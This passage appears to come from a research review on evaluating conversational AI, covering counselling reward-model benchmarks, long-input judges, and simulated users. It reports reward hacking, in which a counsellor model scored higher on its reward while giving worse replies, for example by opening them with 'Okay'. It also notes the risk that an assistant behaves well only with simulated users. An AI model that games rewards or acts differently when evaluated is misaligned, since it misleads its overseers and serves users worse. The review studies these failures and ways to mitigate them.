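Counselling is a harder test because a reply can be wrong because of something the client said weeks earlier. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, some real and some synthetic, each with six sessions. At nearly 14,000 points in these cases, a reward model has to score the counsellor's original reply above bad ones written by language models. Each bad reply has a subtle form of a fault that clients have complained about in therapists, such as not listening. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

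| Judge | Picks the better of two replies | Picks the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialised reward model (8 billion parameters) | 86% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 63% |
| Weakest model tested | 65% | 40% |

Some drop in accuracy from two replies to five is unavoidable, although Zhou and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of weakness. To pick the best of five, a reward model has to rank the right reply above four others. If it were right in 86% of comparisons and its errors were independent, it would pick the best reply only about 56% of the time, so 67% is better than independent errors would predict.

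Accuracy also varied with the type of harm. In choices between two replies, reward models were right about 86% of the time when the counsellor behaved badly in an obvious way, such as by judging the client, and 79% of the time for lasting effects of treatment, such as a loss of hope. They were therefore less accurate on the slow-building harm that forecasts are meant to catch.

PRMB tests how well reward models rate individual turns after a long history, not finished conversations. It condenses that history into a summary plus the most recent messages, so the input stays short. The best reward model did better in late sessions than in early ones, but this doesn't show that it could handle six full transcripts.

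#### Where long inputs cause trouble

Length itself can be a problem. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave four language models pairs of answers to judge, all responding to questions about long texts. Most of the models did very well when the text was under 1,000 tokens. At about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), accuracy fell below 50% for all four. The models often answered in the wrong format or ignored the text, which is probably why they did worse than guessing.

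Tang and colleagues then trained models on long examples. To get reliable labels, they had a strong model judge the answers using only the relevant passages, and then they put the rest of the text back. This raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 43.9%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40.9%. Random guessing would have scored 37.5%, so the best result was only about six points above chance.

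The tasks were mostly questions about documents, summaries, code and maths. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may handle long inputs much better. Still, a conversation of fifty exchanges can easily exceed 4,000 tokens, so a developer should check a judge at that length before training on its scores.

On this evidence, a good reward model can usually pick the better of two next replies when it has a summary of a long history. None of these three studies compared reward models' judgments with people's on long finished conversations, so the models' accuracy on those is largely unknown.

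### Higher scores and worse counselling

A reward model that is accurate before training can still be open to reward hacking during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a model that plays a counsellor. Their reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. They used MindEval, a test of whole mental-health conversations, as a separate check.

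The counsellor was first trained on single replies. The reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. By the end, around 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. In a similar experiment with short stories, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end.

The same thing happened with multi-turn training. Baldo and colleagues had the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient, continuing its own conversation each time. This might have helped, because one "Okay" is harmless, but a reward model that has already seen three in the same conversation might mark down the fourth. MindEval scores still rose at first and then fell, while the reward continued to rise.

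The reward in this experiment was the average of the scores for single replies, and every reply in a conversation received the same credit. The experiment therefore shows that training on longer conversations doesn't fix a flawed turn-level reward, but it is only limited evidence about conversation-level ratings. A rating of the finished conversation might be harder to game, or models might just find other ways to game it.

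Retraining the reward model didn't help either. Baldo and colleagues went back to single replies and added about 15,000 pairs in which the worse reply contained one of the tricks they had found. The counsellor then learned tricks that were mostly new. A reward model trained on raters' forecasts would probably have the same weakness, since the assistant would exploit the model's errors in predicting those forecasts, however good the raters were.

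What did help was watching for tricks during training. Every five steps, another language model read 32 of the counsellor's recent replies and could write a new penalty, for example for asking several questions at once. The reward then became

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

With these penalties, MindEval scores stayed high in both single-turn and multi-turn training. The single-turn runs ended at 3.84, compared with 3.39 without the penalties, and the advantage remained when other models were the judges. But this method can penalise a trick only after it has appeared in several replies.

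### Simulated users are too easy to please

An assistant trained on simulated conversations learns what works on simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated users differ from people. They recruited 451 participants to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. They scored similarity on an index from 0 to 100 that combined how the customers wrote, shared information and reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded, and how the customers rated it. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0.

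The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where people would object. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated more generously than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings higher by 18% of the scale. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users.

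*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a travel-planning task. When the assistant asks how the user is doing, a real person says only that they're fine. A chat model playing the same user also writes that it is in town for the day and wants places with outdoor seating. Messages from such models contained about 3 to 7 preferences each, compared with 0.9 for people, although part of the difference came from how closely the models copied the wording of their instructions.

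This matters a great deal for training an assistant to ask questions. If simulated users volunteer everything, the assistant may learn that it doesn't need to ask. In the family conversation, for example, a simulated man might have explained his sister's finances in his first message instead of at turn 5. If simulated users answer every question patiently, the assistant may learn that asking has no downside.

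Kang and colleagues recommend models trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, because these models write messages that are more varied and closer to what people write. Their messages are sometimes off topic, so a second model can choose the best of several candidates without rewriting it.

Automatic judges may fail to detect that a simulator is unrealistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model rated simulated users higher than the reference dialogues (0.851 vs. 0.772). The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated conversations being longer and more cooperative, and warn against concluding that the simulated users were more human.

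The best test of a simulator is whether training with it produces an assistant that people prefer. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Two language models that knew the user's goal scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10. One simulator was a chat model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model trained on what real people had written to ChatGPT. The researchers then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

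| Comparison | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against the original assistant | 51% |
| Trained with the simulator that learned from real users, against the original | 58% |
| Trained with the simulator that learned from real users, against the role-playing one | 57% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the reward but made no clear difference to people. Training with the simulator that had learned from real users helped, mostly with open-ended work such as creative writing. On a benchmark of real requests, larger versions of that simulator produced better assistants, but using a larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement.

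The first row seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also trained with a role-playing simulator and did please its users. CollabLLM was a larger model, and its study covered only document writing, where useful questions are fairly predictable. A role-playing simulator may be good enough for a narrow task like that but not for general conversation.

A realistic-looking simulator doesn't necessarily train a better assistant either. On the index from the airline and shop tasks, several small models built to imitate users scored below ordinary chat models. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on real messages in much the same way as the successful simulator in Suh and colleagues' experiment, but scored only 62.0. The tasks and model sizes differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason to test the finished assistant on people.

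An easier check to run first is to test each assistant with simulators it hadn't been trained with, as Suh and colleagues did. The assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator that had learned from real messages, whereas the assistant trained with that simulator did well with both kinds. Kang and colleagues warn that an assistant that can tell simulated users from real ones may learn to behave well only with the simulated ones, and this check might not catch that.
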